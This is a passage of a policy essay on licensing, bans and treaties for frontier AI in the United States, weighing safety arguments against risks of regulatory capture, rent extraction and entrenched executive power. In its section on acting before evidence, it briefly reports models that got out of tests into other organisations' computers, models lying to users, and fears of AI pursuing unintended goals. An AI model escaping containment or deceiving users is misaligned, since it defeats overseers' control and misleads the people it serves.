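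Mowshowitz, who wants stronger regulation than Anthropic does, replies that officials already block models ad hoc, and that a formal mechanism that developers could quickly challenge in court would be much better. That is true only if officials use it. The Center for American Progress has the better proposal, which would apply disclosure, judicial review and any congressional override to every restriction on a model, regardless of the legal authority behind the restriction.

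Such a law would be hard to pass because the president would have to sign away some of his own freedom of action. Democrats won both chambers in November 2026, with at least 259 seats in the House and 56 in the Senate (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026, *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup*). Overriding a veto takes two-thirds of each chamber, or 290 and 67 votes if every member votes. The White House would probably resist less if a bill gave the executive a new power without limiting its existing ones, but that bill would do nothing for a reader concerned only about official abuse.

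## The case for broad powers or an outright ban

A narrow statute lets officials act only on dangers Congress has listed, and usually only once there is evidence about a particular model. The Frontier Act, for example, would let the commerce secretary suspend a company's AI development over an "imminent catastrophic risk", according to WLRN's *With doomsday AI scenarios floated, what regulations are lawmakers pushing?* People who think advanced AI could kill everyone may doubt that this evidence will arrive in time. Some of them want a regulator with authority over every stage of development, and others want to ban the most capable systems.

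### Acting before there is evidence

Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025) make the argument at length in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*. They work at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a nonprofit, and define superintelligence as AI substantially smarter than humans at all cognitive tasks. They mainly fear that it would pursue goals its developers never intended. Training adjusts a model's weights automatically, so nobody can write a particular goal into them, and developers have not managed to stop current models from lying to users. A capable enough model could do damage from inside the developer's data centre, before anybody applied to release it. Nobody can reliably predict when a dangerous ability will appear, so Scher and colleagues want governments to set a low limit and enforce it before training starts.

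Events in 2026 support part of this. MeriTalk's *Sen. Sanders Introduces Bill to Ban Superintelligent AI* lists incidents in which models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta got out of tests and into other organisations' computers. A rule that covered only release would probably not have prevented them. But the harm was limited, and researchers disagree about how likely anything far worse is. Scher and colleagues cite a 2023 survey that asked people at top AI conferences about a future in which AI outperforms humans at every task. In it, 38% saw at least a 10% chance of an "extremely bad" outcome, such as extinction, while the majority put the chance lower.

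### ControlAI's three licences

*A New Regulator for Advanced AI Systems*, by the campaign group ControlAI, proposes a regulator with broad powers. Congress would turn the government's AI testing institute into an independent agency that issues three kinds of licence. A developer would need a training licence for any run above 10^25 operations. The owner of a data centre would need a compute licence if the site can perform more than 10^17 operations a second, and would have to track its hardware and check who its customers are. A company that builds a product on a licensed model would need an application licence and would have to declare the product's purpose and sector. The agency would automatically approve a product if it closely resembled a licensed one and the model had gained no significant new abilities.

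The compute threshold is low. About 250 chips of the kind in the earlier training example would reach it, even though they would need more than three years to complete a run of 10^25 operations. The application licence applies even more widely. A hospital that wanted to build a triage tool on Larkfield's model would need its own permission, so an official could hurt Larkfield by holding up its customers, without acting against the company directly.

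A panel of commissioners would lead the agency. The president would nominate them for staggered terms and choose the chair, the Senate would confirm them, and neither party could hold more than a bare majority of seats. A separate AI Security Board of experts would set the thresholds for licences and could order a dangerous model to be shut down. ControlAI does not say who would appoint the board's members or could dismiss them, although the board would hold the strongest powers in the plan.

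The standard is also loose. Applicants would submit plans for managing risk, including procedures to shut down any system that poses "unacceptable levels of risk", and the regulator would have to define that phrase. Some prohibitions would apply to models of any size. Developers could not build an AI that surpasses human intelligence in general tasks, or one that improves other AI systems. Models could not access outside systems, "even with authorisation", if the regulator considered the access unsafe.

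A supporter can reply that the wording needs to be loose, since a precise list would cover only the dangers somebody has already imagined. That is a fair reply if the commissioners are honest, but dishonest ones could use the same wording to invent a danger. ControlAI relies mainly on the balance between the parties to prevent abuse, and that balance gives much less protection if a president can dismiss commissioners at will.

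### The Sanders and Casar bill

Senator Bernie Sanders, an independent from Vermont, and Representative Greg Casar, a Democrat from Texas, want to ban superintelligence permanently. They announced the Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act on 3 September and introduced it on 23 September. Sanders was the first prominent American politician to call for an outright ban, according to Axios' *Bernie Sanders floats ban on superintelligent AI* (2026).

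The bill covers much more than superintelligence. Stan (2026) explains in *Sanders superintelligence ban would pause AI and jail violators* that it would immediately pause work on systems trained with 10^25 or more operations. The pause would end once a new Department of Artificial Intelligence was fully staffed and had set clear rules. After that, a company would need a charter from the department to build or sell such systems. It would also have to submit a plan before development and obtain final approval before public deployment, according to Roll Call's *AI ‘superintelligence’ ban proposed by Casar, Sanders* (2026).

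Tom's Guide's *A new bill could ban powerful AI in the US* adds that the department could order a company to disconnect, modify or disable a system. Some violators could go to prison for up to 20 years. A company could forfeit its intellectual property or face what the sponsors call the "corporate death penalty", which forces it to dissolve.

*Sen. Bernie Sanders unveils bill to ban artificial superintelligence* (Los Angeles Times, 2026) reports that several employees of AI companies endorsed the bill, including an OpenAI safety researcher. The Alliance for Secure AI, which campaigns on the same risks, praised the sponsors but asked for "a more measured approach". According to *Sanders, Casar Unveil Bill to Ban AI Superintelligence* (Common Dreams), the sponsors wanted Democrats to make the bill a priority if they retook Congress in the November 2026 midterms. But President Trump told the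 United Nations that his government would "only encourage superintelligence". Even if Congress overrode his veto, he would still nominate the secretary who enforced the ban.

### A treaty to halt development

A ban in one country might not delay superintelligence for long. Scher and colleagues estimate that if the United States paused alone, the nearest Chinese company would catch up in around six months. The Sanders and Casar bill would direct the government to seek international agreements, and Scher and colleagues have drafted one.

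The United States and China would lead a coalition and be the first members of its governing council. The agreement would forbid any training run above 10^24 operations. Runs between 10^22 and 10^24 would need approval and monitoring, and smaller ones would need neither. Larkfield's planned run of 8 × 10^25 is 80 times the limit. Nobody could train a new model at the scale of DeepSeek-R1, a Chinese model that took about 4 × 10^24 operations, though people could keep using existing models. Anyone with more computing power than 16 of Nvidia's H100 chips, which together cost about $500,000 in 2025, would have to keep it in a monitored facility.

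The draft also restricts research, because better algorithms would undermine a limit on computation. Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that the computation needed for a given ability falls to a third each year. After five years at that rate, a training run of 10^24 operations would achieve what takes 243 times as many today. Governments would have to keep lowering the limit, eventually to the level of home computers, or stop people from improving the algorithms. Scher and colleagues choose to restrict research, though they call this "normally a bad idea". Officials would interview researchers, run whistleblower programmes and check that permitted training runs used only approved methods. If a country or a rogue group kept working towards superintelligence, the coalition would start with diplomacy and sanctions and could go as far as disrupting the project.

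### The argument from unequal stakes

Supporters of broad powers can concede almost everything opponents predict about abuse, including that officials will favour their friends, punish critics and delay good models for years. Voters can eventually replace those officials and Congress can repeal the law, but human extinction would be irreversible.

Some invented numbers show how strong the argument is. Count the damage from an abused licence, up to the day Congress repeals it, as 1, and count extinction as 1,000. Let d be the amount by which the licence reduces the probability of extinction. Even if abuse is certain, the licence is worth having when

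d × 1,000 > 1

or when it reduces the probability by more than a tenth of a percentage point. Many people would count extinction as far worse than that, and an even smaller reduction would then be enough.

Here, d is the amount by which a power would reduce the risk, not the size of the risk itself. Someone who puts the risk of extinction at 10% may still think that an American licence would barely reduce it, because a foreign company could train the same model a few months later. If a narrow statute would already stop the most dangerous releases, d should include only the further reduction from a broader power.

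The argument also assumes that abuse is temporary. Congress can repeal a law only while elections still work, and control over AI might help a government stop them from working. It could approve models for its own surveillance and propaganda, refuse similar tools to its opponents, and set conditions on what everyone else's models may output, as Loesel says China's government already does.

Suppose a permanent dictatorship is half as bad as extinction, and the licence raises the probability of one by r. The condition becomes

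d × 1,000 > 1 + (r × 500)

A licence that reduces the risk of extinction by one percentage point is worth having only if r is below 1.8%. Nobody can estimate r or the reduction in risk that precisely, so the argument from unequal stakes is not decisive if the abuse could also be permanent.

Scher and colleagues accept that a government could misuse the power to control AI infrastructure, monitor training runs and track researchers. But they think an international agreement to halt development would probably reduce the overall danger of concentrated power. Without one, they expect a private company to build superintelligence, perhaps with government help. If it obeyed its makers, between one and ten people might control the most powerful technology in existence, with little to stop them from ruling permanently. They argue that a halt would prevent this and give countries time to set up better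 institutions, while international control, narrow legal authority and transparency would reduce the remaining danger.

This reply is a good defence of a halt that also binds governments. It is a much weaker defence of a licence like ControlAI's, under which very powerful models could still exist and officials would choose who may build them. The reply also compares a halt with an unregulated race, so it does not show that a halt is safer than a narrow statute. The protections Scher and colleagues mention would depend partly on the governments they are meant to restrain.

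### Whether a ban leaves less to trade

A flat ban on a certain kind of system does look harder to abuse in one respect, because officials have no approval to sell. An official who can approve a model can ask for something in return, a practice known as rent extraction.

This works only for systems that are banned outright. Larkfield's planned model would exceed the 10^25 threshold in the Sanders and Casar bill but might not be superintelligent. If it isn't, the company would wait out the pause and then apply for a charter and final approval. For Larkfield, the bill would then be a licensing law with unusually harsh penalties, and officials would have at least as much to bargain with as under an ordinary licence.

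Officials can also trade leniency. Roll Call reports that the bill would ban systems with "superintelligence precursor characteristics", which include the capacity to deceive humans. If current models already lie to users, as Scher and colleagues say, a literal reading of that definition might cover most chatbots. ControlAI's rule against AI that improves other AI has a similar problem, since some large technology companies claim that AI writes a substantial part of their code. When nearly every company is breaking the law, an official can pick which ones to pursue. The threat of prison or dissolution would make that official's goodwill very valuable.

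The treaty is harder to abuse because it sets a numerical limit, which an American official presumably could not raise for a favoured company without China's agreement. But training runs below the limit would still need approval, and the two governments could bargain over the limit, perhaps raising it in exchange for lower tariffs.

### Definitions, state projects and the end of a ban

The definition of superintelligence changed within three weeks. Sanders and Casar's first summary, *The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*, covered systems that "match or exceed" human performance across "a broad range" of domains or tasks. An official could have argued that this included models already on sale. The later press release, reprinted in Orlando Advocate's *Sanders, Casar Introduce Legislation to Create New Federal Agency*, covers only systems that exceed humans across "most domains".

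That is narrower, but officials still choose the domains and which humans to compare the model with. Suppose Larkfield's model beats the average adult in 70 of 100 tests and the best specialist in 20. The model is illegal if officials compare it with the average adult, but if they compare it with specialists, it is an ordinary advanced model that needs a charter.

The first summary also covered AI that could disempower humanity, including by "overthrowing or undermining" the American government. A hostile official might have tried to stretch "undermining" to cover a model that writes effective criticism of the president. The press release improves on this by mentioning only overthrowing the government.

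Some bills would let officials revisit the definition. The Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act, a bill before the U.S. Congress, starts with a threshold of 10^26 operations but would allow a cabinet secretary to propose a replacement by rule.

The government's own projects may matter most for entrenchment. The Sanders and Casar press release describes a ban on any "person or entity" developing superintelligence. American courts usually presume that "person" in a statute does not include the federal government, so a ban meant to bind the Pentagon should name federal agencies. Otherwise it could remove every private competitor and leave the state free to continue. The Risk Evaluation Act goes partway toward that outcome, since the copy on congress.wiki calls for options to prevent or manage superintelligence, including "potential nationalization". The treaty would restrain government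 projects more effectively because each government would be looking for the other's secret ones.

Officials would also have discretion over when restrictions end. Congress would have to repeal the permanent ban in the Sanders and Casar bill, but the pause depends on the department's staffing and rules. A president who disliked the pause could fill the posts quickly and approve weak rules, while one who disliked the industry could prolong the pause by leaving a few posts empty.

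Scher and colleagues suggest several conditions for ending their halt, which might last for decades. Researchers would need a record of solving alignment problems over several years and a consensus that their methods work. Somebody would have to decide when that consensus existed. Another possible condition is a globally monitored project that develops advanced AI cautiously. If that project were the only lawful route to superintelligence, its leaders would have more power than any licensing official, and the draft would need to settle who they are before the halt ends.

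## Who gains control of a licensing power

Each of the three positions includes a guess about who would control the licensor. Public choice economists have studied this question since the 1960s, mainly in older industries such as airlines, trucking and drugs. Most of their models predict industry capture, but an influential one predicts that politicians will use regulation to extract payments from companies.

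### Regulation as something an industry buys

In *The Logic of Collective Action* (1965), the economist Mancur Olson argued that small groups with large stakes organise more easily than large groups with small ones. Suppose a rule costs each of 200 million AI users $5 a year and passes the money to five developers. Finding out about the rule would take a user more than $5 worth of time, so almost nobody objects. Each developer gains $200 million a year and can hire lobbyists to defend the rule. If one developer left the lobbying bill to the other four, they would soon notice.

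George Stigler, an economist at the University of Chicago, took from Olson the idea that compact groups of producers would beat unorganised consumers, as ProMarket (2021) explains. He argued in *The theory of economic regulation* (1971) that industries usually acquire regulation for their own benefit. In his account, an industry gets regulation from a political party in return for the votes and resources the party needs, which the industry can supply through, for instance, campaign contributions or jobs for party workers.

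Stigler thought that any industry with enough political power would try to control who may enter the business. His main example was American limits on oil imports, which cost consumers about $5 billion a year. The industry would have gained as much from $2.5 billion in cash, but new refiners could have claimed a share of the cash. He also noted that the Civil Aeronautics Board had not allowed a single new trunk airline since Congress created it in 1938. The number of federally licensed trucking companies in operation fell from 21,044 in 1944 to 15,923 in 1959, although trucks were carrying far more freight. A frontier AI licence would also control entry, so Stigler's theory predicts that the largest developers would seek a licensing requirement and shape its tests to suit themselves.

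An industry can also use regulation against a product that competes with its own. In the early 1930s, railways were losing short-distance freight to trucks. Texas and Louisiana limited trucks to 7,000 pounds if they served two or more railway stations, and so competed with the trains, but allowed 14,000 pounds if they served only one. This supports Ball's worry that lawyers, doctors and other professions would use an AI regulator to slow down a competitor. Private interests would then control the regulator, but they would be the professions rather than the companies it regulates.

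Sam Peltzman, another Chicago economist, made the theory less one-sided in 1976. In his model, a politician who favours an industry wins its support but loses votes as consumers' costs rise. The politician therefore gives the industry only part of what it wants, stopping when further help would lose more support than it gains. Conversable Economist's *Peltzman on Stigler on Regulation* (2022) describes Peltzman's later view that even useful safety rules can reduce competition. Large drug companies can more easily afford the trials the FDA requires, and the cost of complying with the 2010 banking reforms drove out many smaller banks. So if a licence kept small AI developers out, that would not show that large developers had used political influence to get it.

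The economist Bruce Yandle described an alliance between people who want a rule for moral reasons and people who profit from it. His example was a ban on Sunday alcohol sales, which Baptists supported on principle and bootleggers welcomed because it closed their legal competitors for a day. The Baptists provided a respectable public argument, and the bootleggers had money for friendly politicians. In AI, safety campaigners could supply the argument for licensing, and a developer that can afford to comply could supply the lobbyists.

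Yandle's theory can hold even if everyone is sincere. Anthropic's staff could all believe that AI may cause a catastrophe, and the company could still prefer the version of a safety law that burdens its competitors most. The content of the law is therefore better evidence than its supporters' motives. Anthropic's proposal to exempt small developers fits the theory badly. Its framework would also make things harder for developers that publish their weights, which fits the theory better.

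Stigler also described how political capture could arise. Competition between parties limits what each can demand from an industry, because the industry can help elect another. If one party kept its rivals from competing, Stigler expected it to invite requests for protective laws and demand more in return.

### What the agency knows and Congress does not

Stigler said little about how an agency could serve an industry without Congress noticing. *The Politics of Government Decision-Making* (1991), by the economists Jean-Jacques Laffont and Jean Tirole, explains this with a model of Congress, an agency and a company. The company knows how cheaply it could operate. The agency sometimes finds out, but Congress learns only what the agency reports. If an honest report would reduce the company's profit, the company will reward the agency's officials for keeping quiet, perhaps with the promise of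 a job.

Congress can anticipate this and make the secret less valuable, for example by letting the company keep less of any money it saves by cutting costs. The company then gains less from hiding how low its costs are, but it also has less reason to cut them.

The model is about costs, but similar reasoning applies to safety tests. Suppose the agency's testers find that a certain kind of prompt defeats the safeguards on Larkfield's model. Reporting it would delay the release, so Larkfield would benefit greatly from their silence. A legislature that distrusted the testers might reasonably choose a crude rule, such as a compute threshold, that leaves them less to hide. But the rule would lead to more mistakes, holding back some safe models and letting through some dangerous ones.

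According to a working-paper summary of *The politics of government decision-making*, the group willing to pay most does not always win, and an interest group has more power where Congress knows less. In a companion paper, Laffont and Tirole considered public hearings, where advocacy groups can act as watchdogs and challenge a proposed rule. Advocacy groups could do this for AI only if they could examine the test results and had someone who understood them.

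Laffont and Tirole focused mainly on agencies that favour a company, though they also allowed for other interest groups. But if Congress can't tell when an agency has hidden a danger, it probably can't tell when an agency has invented one either. An official under orders to block Larkfield could take advantage of this by inventing a danger.

### Payment for being left alone

In these models, politicians mostly respond to demands from interest groups. Fred McChesney's main criticism of the older theory, according to an Independent Institute review of his later book, was that it treated politicians as passive brokers. In *Rent Extraction and Rent Creation in the Economic Theory of Regulation* (1987), he argued that politicians can also act first. They threaten a company with a costly rule, the company pays, and the rule never takes effect. This is rent extraction, and the theory predicts political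 capture.

McChesney's example begins in 1975, when Congress ordered the Federal Trade Commission to start writing a rule on used-car warranties. Congress vetoed the resulting rule in 1982. Of the 251 legislators who supported the veto and ran again that year, 89% received contributions from the car dealers' association, averaging over $2,300. Only 22% of the 125 who opposed the veto received any, and those who did got about $1,000 each.

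One would also expect these figures from ordinary lobbying, in which an industry helps politicians who already agree with it. The order to write the rule fits McChesney's theory better, because it created the threat that the dealers later paid to remove. But the veto came seven years and several elections after the order, so many of the people who collected the money had not made the threat.

McChesney also argued that Congress, which could already overturn an agency's rule by passing a statute, wanted a veto of its own because the president has to sign a statute and could demand a share of the payment. By the same reasoning, the congressional override that the Center for American Progress suggests for AI restrictions would give a blocked developer a second place to appeal, and perhaps a second group of politicians to pay.

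McChesney later tested his theory with share prices. Sidak (1998), in *The Petty Larceny of the Police Power*, reports that drug companies lost value after the election of President Clinton, whose health plan would have regulated drug prices. Congressional Democrats dropped the plan in September 1994 and Republicans won the election in November, but the companies did not recover their losses. McChesney took the remaining loss as the amount the companies had paid to make the threat go away. But investors may have expected another president to try price controls, which would have kept the shares low even if no company had paid anybody. McChesney conceded that he had no compelling evidence that politicians extract rents more often than they create them.

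### What a ten-week delay is worth

A licensor can make such a threat without proposing a new rule, because it can leave an application unanswered. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a model would earn $100 million a week and the licensor can delay it for ten weeks at no cost to itself. The most that a developer would concede to avoid the delay is

$100 million × 10 = $1 billion

worth of favours. If the law imposes a binding two-week deadline, the most it would concede falls to $200 million.

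The deadline binds officials only if they cannot pause it and a developer that has heard nothing may release the model on the fifteenth day. Even then, officials could threaten to refuse a license. A refusal that kept the model off the market for a year would cost $5.2 billion, and an official with only two weeks could plausibly excuse it by saying there was no time to finish the tests. A short deadline therefore needs a narrow list of reasons for refusal and enough staff to run the tests in time.

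The $1 billion is an upper limit. McChesney was puzzled that politicians seem to collect so little compared with what they threaten to take. Sidak suggests that extraction works best when few people notice it. Larkfield could hardly give a politician's campaign hundreds of millions of dollars secretly. But it could build a data centre in a state the president needs to win, or change how its model answers questions about the president, and present either as a business decision.

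Sidak also thinks companies should refuse to pay and go to court more often. In the 1990s, local telephone companies objected to the prices federal regulators wanted them to charge competitors for using their networks, and persuaded a federal appeals court to suspend the rules and later strike them down. If Larkfield had a 50% chance of getting a court to end the delay at once, its expected loss would fall from $1 billion to $500 million plus legal fees, and officials could demand correspondingly less.

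A court challenge works better against a formal rule than against an agency that has not yet decided. The telephone companies could challenge a published rule, and the court suspended it while the case continued. Larkfield would have to show that an agency still asking questions was acting unlawfully, and ten weeks might pass before a judge decided.

### What would count as proof

The evidence for these theories is weaker than their reputation suggests. Stigler tested his theory on the dates when American states first licensed eleven occupations. He expected large occupations, and those concentrated in cities, to obtain licensing laws earlier because they could organise more easily. More than half of the relationships he measured were not statistically significant. Even for veterinarians, where the fit was best, size and urban concentration explained only about a third of the variation in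 licensing dates between states. Stigler said the results were not robust.

Posner (1974), in *Theories of Economic Regulation*, called the economists' version of capture theory the most promising but found significant weaknesses in both the theory and the research behind it. A later critique in ProMarket lists overclaiming first among the weaknesses of Stigler's 1971 article. Deregulation after 1971 also counts against the theory, since Congress removed most entry controls on airlines and trucking although much of both industries wanted to keep them.

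Part of the difficulty is deciding what counts as capture. Dal Bó reviewed the research on regulatory capture in 2006, covering formal models and studies of regulators who move into industry. *Law Proofing the Future* (2026) quotes his broad definition of capture as the process by which special interests affect state intervention "in any of its forms". Under that definition, Larkfield would have captured the agency even if it only persuaded officials to correct an error in a test.

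The political scientist Daniel Carpenter, co-author of *An FDA for AI?*, and the historian David Moss set a stricter standard. According to Wallach, who reviewed their book, they complained that most people who allege capture do not rigorously try to establish cause and effect. *Preventing regulatory capture* (Carpenter and Moss, 2014) defines capture as industry intentionally, and consistently or repeatedly, turning regulation away from the public interest and towards its own. An accuser therefore has to say what the public interest required, show that policy moved away from it, and trace the shift to something the industry did.

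Moss and Carpenter also distinguished weak capture, which makes regulation less useful, from strong capture, which makes it worse than having no regulation. Only strong capture is a reason not to create a licensing power at all. If large developers made a licence 20% less effective at preventing disasters, the sensible response would be to improve the safeguards. Moss and Carpenter concluded that the older, more extreme diagnoses of capture no longer have compelling evidence, and that capture varies in kind and degree.

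*Reputation and Power* (2010), Carpenter's account of the FDA, offers another explanation for behaviour that looks like capture. He argues that the agency protects its reputation among scientists, doctors, patients and politicians because its power depends on their confidence. An approved drug that kills people damages that reputation visibly, so the agency is cautious. Organised patients can push it to move faster on a disease they care about. Large companies may also get quicker decisions, even without political influence over the agency, because it has dealt with them often and knows how far to trust their data.

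If an agency approves a famous developer in two weeks but makes Larkfield, a small company, wait ten, the delay alone doesn't show why. If the agency was worried about its reputation, more test results should end the delay. If it was extracting rents, Larkfield's application should start moving after the company makes some concession unrelated to safety. If the famous developer had captured the agency, new evidence should help Larkfield less than it deserves to, and other small companies should face the same obstacles. An investigator could look for these differences, but only if the agency kept records of what it asked for and when.

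### Studies of AI companies' influence

Research on AI has concentrated on industry capture. For *How Do AI Companies “Fine-Tune” Policy?* (2024), Wei, Ezell and colleagues conducted 17 anonymous interviews in January and February 2024 with experts from government, universities, think tanks and advocacy groups. The researchers contacted no one who worked for a company that develops general-purpose models. The interviewer asked each expert what AI companies wanted, then showed them a list of ways companies might influence policy and asked which were most important.

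In 15 interviews, the experts pointed to agenda-setting, or influencing which problems policymakers discuss. Direct advocacy came up in 13, influence through academic research in 10, and control over information in 9. One former congressional staffer said that companies like to argue about technical details, where they know far more than officials do. Others described companies hiring from government. Cédric O, a former senior French official, co-founded the AI company Mistral and then lobbied for an exemption in the European Union's AI Act that would have helped the company.

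Most of the experts did not think that companies had captured American AI policy. They usually feared that capture would lead to weak rules or none. Only three discussed companies using policy to affect competition. One said that developers were not yet trying to keep out rivals because AI was not yet a commercial success for them, which is a much less convincing reason now that the largest developers sell their models widely. Another thought that regulatory barriers were irrelevant when a training run costs a billion dollars.

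These findings count against the simplest version of Stigler's theory, in which the industry's main aim is to obtain a licence that excludes competitors. They are weaker evidence of what companies would do once a licence existed, because no law on general-purpose AI was being enforced in the United States or Europe at the time. The study also measured experts' opinions, and showing them a list may have influenced their answers. Because it covered only influence by industry, it could not have detected politicians using regulation against companies.

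*Big AI's Regulatory Capture* (Birhane, Angius and colleagues, 2026) is a larger study with similar limits. It identified 27 patterns of corporate influence and searched for them in 100 news articles about the AI Act negotiations and three international AI summits between 2023 and 2025. It found 249 cases, most often arguments such as "regulation stifles innovation" and disputed or unlawful treatment of existing laws, including those on privacy and copyright.

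The count shows that journalists often reported companies resisting regulation. It doesn't show that the resistance changed a law or that the change harmed the public, and Carpenter and Moss's standard would require evidence of both. An executive who says that a rule will slow innovation may be wrong or self-interested, but may also be right. Companies sometimes accuse each other of capture out of self-interest too. *Reverse regulatory capture*, a post on the forum LessWrong, describes industries that complain of capture to defeat regulation they dislike.

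Lobbying figures have the same weakness as evidence, because total spending is a poor guide to which side will get what it wants. Wei and colleagues cite a count in which the number of lobbyists working on AI in Washington rose by 120% in 2023, with industry hiring 85% of them. Anthropic has since increased its lobbying, but it wants a law that would let officials block its models, while other companies pay lobbyists to oppose such laws.

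### Few companies, scarce expertise and a government customer

Olson's theory suggests that frontier developers should be easy to organise because there are so few of them. But rules that suit a company that keeps its weights private would hurt one that publishes them, so a single faction is more likely to capture an agency than the whole industry is. The developers' customers could also resist licensing. Stigler found that states tended to license occupations whose members seldom worked for businesses, since businesses have the motive and the means to oppose licensing. Vets obtained licences later in states with a lot of livestock, where farmers would have paid higher fees. Banks and software companies that buy AI models are in a similar position, and are much better organised than a barber's customers.

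Rent extraction is easier when an industry has few companies. An official can threaten one developer without writing a rule that angers thousands of businesses. The other developers may stay quiet, because if Larkfield's model is ten weeks late, they can take some of the $100 million a week it would have earned. McChesney expected politicians to extract little from new industries, which have little capital. Sidak replied that success in an innovative industry attracts politicians, and gave Microsoft as an example. Sidak's prediction seems to fit frontier AI better, because the industry is new but already has very valuable companies and data centres that cannot move abroad.

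*Law Proofing the Future* lists rapid innovation and the gap in knowledge between industry and regulators, both present in AI, among the conditions that encourage capture. An agency that needs people who understand the newest models will have to hire many of them from developers, and may later lose them to developers. Rival developers offer some protection because they have the expertise and the incentive to expose a misleading safety test. That protection fails when every company's models share the same weakness, because no company gains by drawing attention to it. It may also fail when officials invent a danger, if the companies that could contradict them are waiting for licences.

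Governments also buy AI models, so officials can offer or withhold contracts, and a developer that disappoints them could lose a contract as well as time. But a government that wants a model for its own work has a reason to approve it quickly. The licensor in the example could no longer delay without consequences, because other parts of the government would go ten weeks without the model and would complain.

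Officials could avoid that drawback by using the model themselves while keeping it from the public. Larkfield would then depend for its revenue on the government, which was also delaying its licence. A licensing law could bar officials from using a model whose release they had delayed on safety grounds, although defence agencies would probably demand an exception.

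## Why powers pass to successors and when rivals restrain themselves

Theories of capture and rent extraction mostly concern who controls a licensor at a given moment. A licensing statute would probably outlast those people. If Congress passed one in 2027 and it was still in force in 2047, at least four presidents would have held the power, and possibly six. When passing the law, Congress would know only who the first of them was. So it matters whether a later Congress could take the power back, and whether presidents who expect to lose office would hesitate to abuse it.

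### Thirty-four senators

Congress creates a power by ordinary statute, with a majority in each chamber and the president's signature. If Congress later votes to repeal the statute, a president who wants to keep the power can veto the repeal. An override needs two-thirds of each chamber, so 34 senators can preserve a power that the other 66 and the entire House want to abolish. Some of those 34 may disapprove of how the president is using the power but think a badly run licensing system is safer than none.

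Even a president who wants repeal may not get it. Under Senate rules, most bills need 60 votes to end debate, so 41 senators can block a repeal. The president could tell the agency to approve every application, but his successor would still inherit the full licensing power.

For half a century, Congress had an easier way to reverse executive decisions. It granted the executive broad powers through statutes that let one or both chambers cancel particular uses of those powers without the president's consent. The U.S. Supreme Court ended these legislative vetoes in *INS v. Chadha* (1983).

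Jagdish Chadha, who was born in Kenya and held a British passport, had overstayed a student visa. In 1974 an immigration judge suspended his deportation because he had lived in the country for more than seven years, was of good character and would suffer extreme hardship if he had to leave. Immigration law let either chamber of Congress overrule such a decision. In December 1975, three days before the deadline, the House overruled the judge in the cases of Chadha and five other people. It passed the resolution before the text had been printed, without debate or a recorded vote.

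The Court held that the House's resolution was in effect legislation. It changed Chadha's legal rights, which Congress could otherwise have done only by passing a law, so it needed the Senate's agreement and a chance for the president to veto it. The Court said that Congress "must abide by its delegation of authority" until it changes that delegation by statute.

Justice Byron White, dissenting, counted nearly 200 provisions that the ruling would void, including ones on war powers, national emergencies, arms sales and nuclear exports. White argued that presidents had generally accepted the legislative veto in exchange for broad grants of power, and that Congress had used it. For instance, the chambers had rejected 23 of 115 presidential plans for reorganising the government. Without the veto, he thought, Congress would have to choose between writing impossibly detailed laws and handing over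 authority with no reliable check.

The Court struck out only the legislative veto. The attorney general kept his power to suspend deportations, and Congress lost its check on how he used it. If a licensing law had a similar clause, a court could likewise strike out the clause and leave the licensing power in place. The congressional override that the Center for American Progress suggests for AI restrictions would therefore have to be a bill that the president can veto, which Congress can already pass. Congress had to amend the National Emergencies Act in this way after *Chadha*. In 2019 both chambers voted to end the emergency that President Trump had declared at the Mexican border, but he vetoed the resolution and the House fell short of the two-thirds needed to override him.

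*Chadha* left Congress free to put time limits on the powers it grants. The Court quoted James Madison's prediction, at the convention of 1787, that legislators would limit the duration of doubtful laws so "as to require renewal instead of repeal". Under a sunset clause, a power lapses unless Congress renews it, so a majority of either chamber can end the power by not renewing it, without having to pass a repeal.

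### What remains after an emergency

Votes are only part of the reason powers last. The economist Robert Higgs argued in *Crisis and Leviathan* (1987) that American government grew in jumps during the two world wars and the Depression. It shrank after each crisis, but not to the size it would have been had the crisis never happened. An emergency leaves behind staff and beneficiaries who would lose from a return to normal, court rulings that upheld the new powers, and a public used to those powers. Emergency laws also remain in force and can be used for other purposes. In 1933 President Roosevelt closed the country's banks under the Trading with the Enemy Act, which Congress had passed in 1917 for the war with Germany.

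If Congress created an AI licence after a frightening incident, the law would soon have defenders of this kind. Evaluators would earn their living from it, and developers that had already paid to comply might prefer to keep it.

However, Lewis (2002), in *The Politics of Agency Termination*, found that 62% of the American agencies created between 1946 and 1997 had been terminated. Political turnover was one of the main causes, because an agency is in more danger once its opponents gain power. This casts doubt on the popular belief that agencies are immortal.

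But Congress can abolish an agency and keep its powers. As Rui de Figueiredo recounts in *Electoral Competition, Political Uncertainty and Policy Insulation* (2001), it abolished the Federal Radio Commission in 1934 and gave its authority over broadcasting licences to the new Federal Communications Commission. Higgs and Lewis could both be right, since Higgs was writing about the reach of government and Lewis about how long organisations last. Higgs's claim matters more to a developer such as Larkfield, the hypothetical AI company from earlier examples, because it makes little difference to the company which agency is holding up its application.

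### Protecting an agency from the next government

The people who create an agency know that they may lose the next election. The political scientist Terry Moe built a theory on this in *The Politics of Bureaucratic Structure* (1989). Today's winners can design an agency however they like, but they have no lasting right to control it, and their opponents will look for chances to impose structures that hamper it. The winners therefore try to insulate it by writing detailed mandates and procedures, hiring professionals who will guard their own independence, restricting oversight by politicians and giving the courts a larger role. Moe thought this made agencies clumsy by design, because rules that stop opponents from wrecking an agency also hinder its supporters.

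Some of these devices are much more useful than others for a licensing power. A detailed mandate limits what a hostile successor can do, but restricting oversight protects whoever runs the agency, including people who have captured it. Professional staff may resist an improper order, but perhaps not for long if the president can dismiss their superiors.

*Structure and Process, Politics and Policy* (McCubbins, Noll and Weingast, 1989) explains why leaving an agency free and correcting it when it goes wrong often fails. To illustrate with invented numbers, suppose the strictness of a licensing regime runs from 0 to 100. The House wants 30, the Senate 50 and the president 70, and they pass a law that everyone takes to mean 50. The agency, whose head the president chose, then applies it at 65. Both chambers want to return to 50, but the president prefers 65, so he vetoes the correction. If the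 agency had drifted to 35 instead, the House would have refused to pass a correction.

When the agency's policy is between 30 and 70, at least one of the three prefers it to any given change. All three want to rein the agency in only when its policy is outside that range, at 90 for example, and even then the president may hold out for 60 rather than the original 50. McCubbins and colleagues leave veto overrides out of their model, but an override would rarely change the result because 34 senators can block it.

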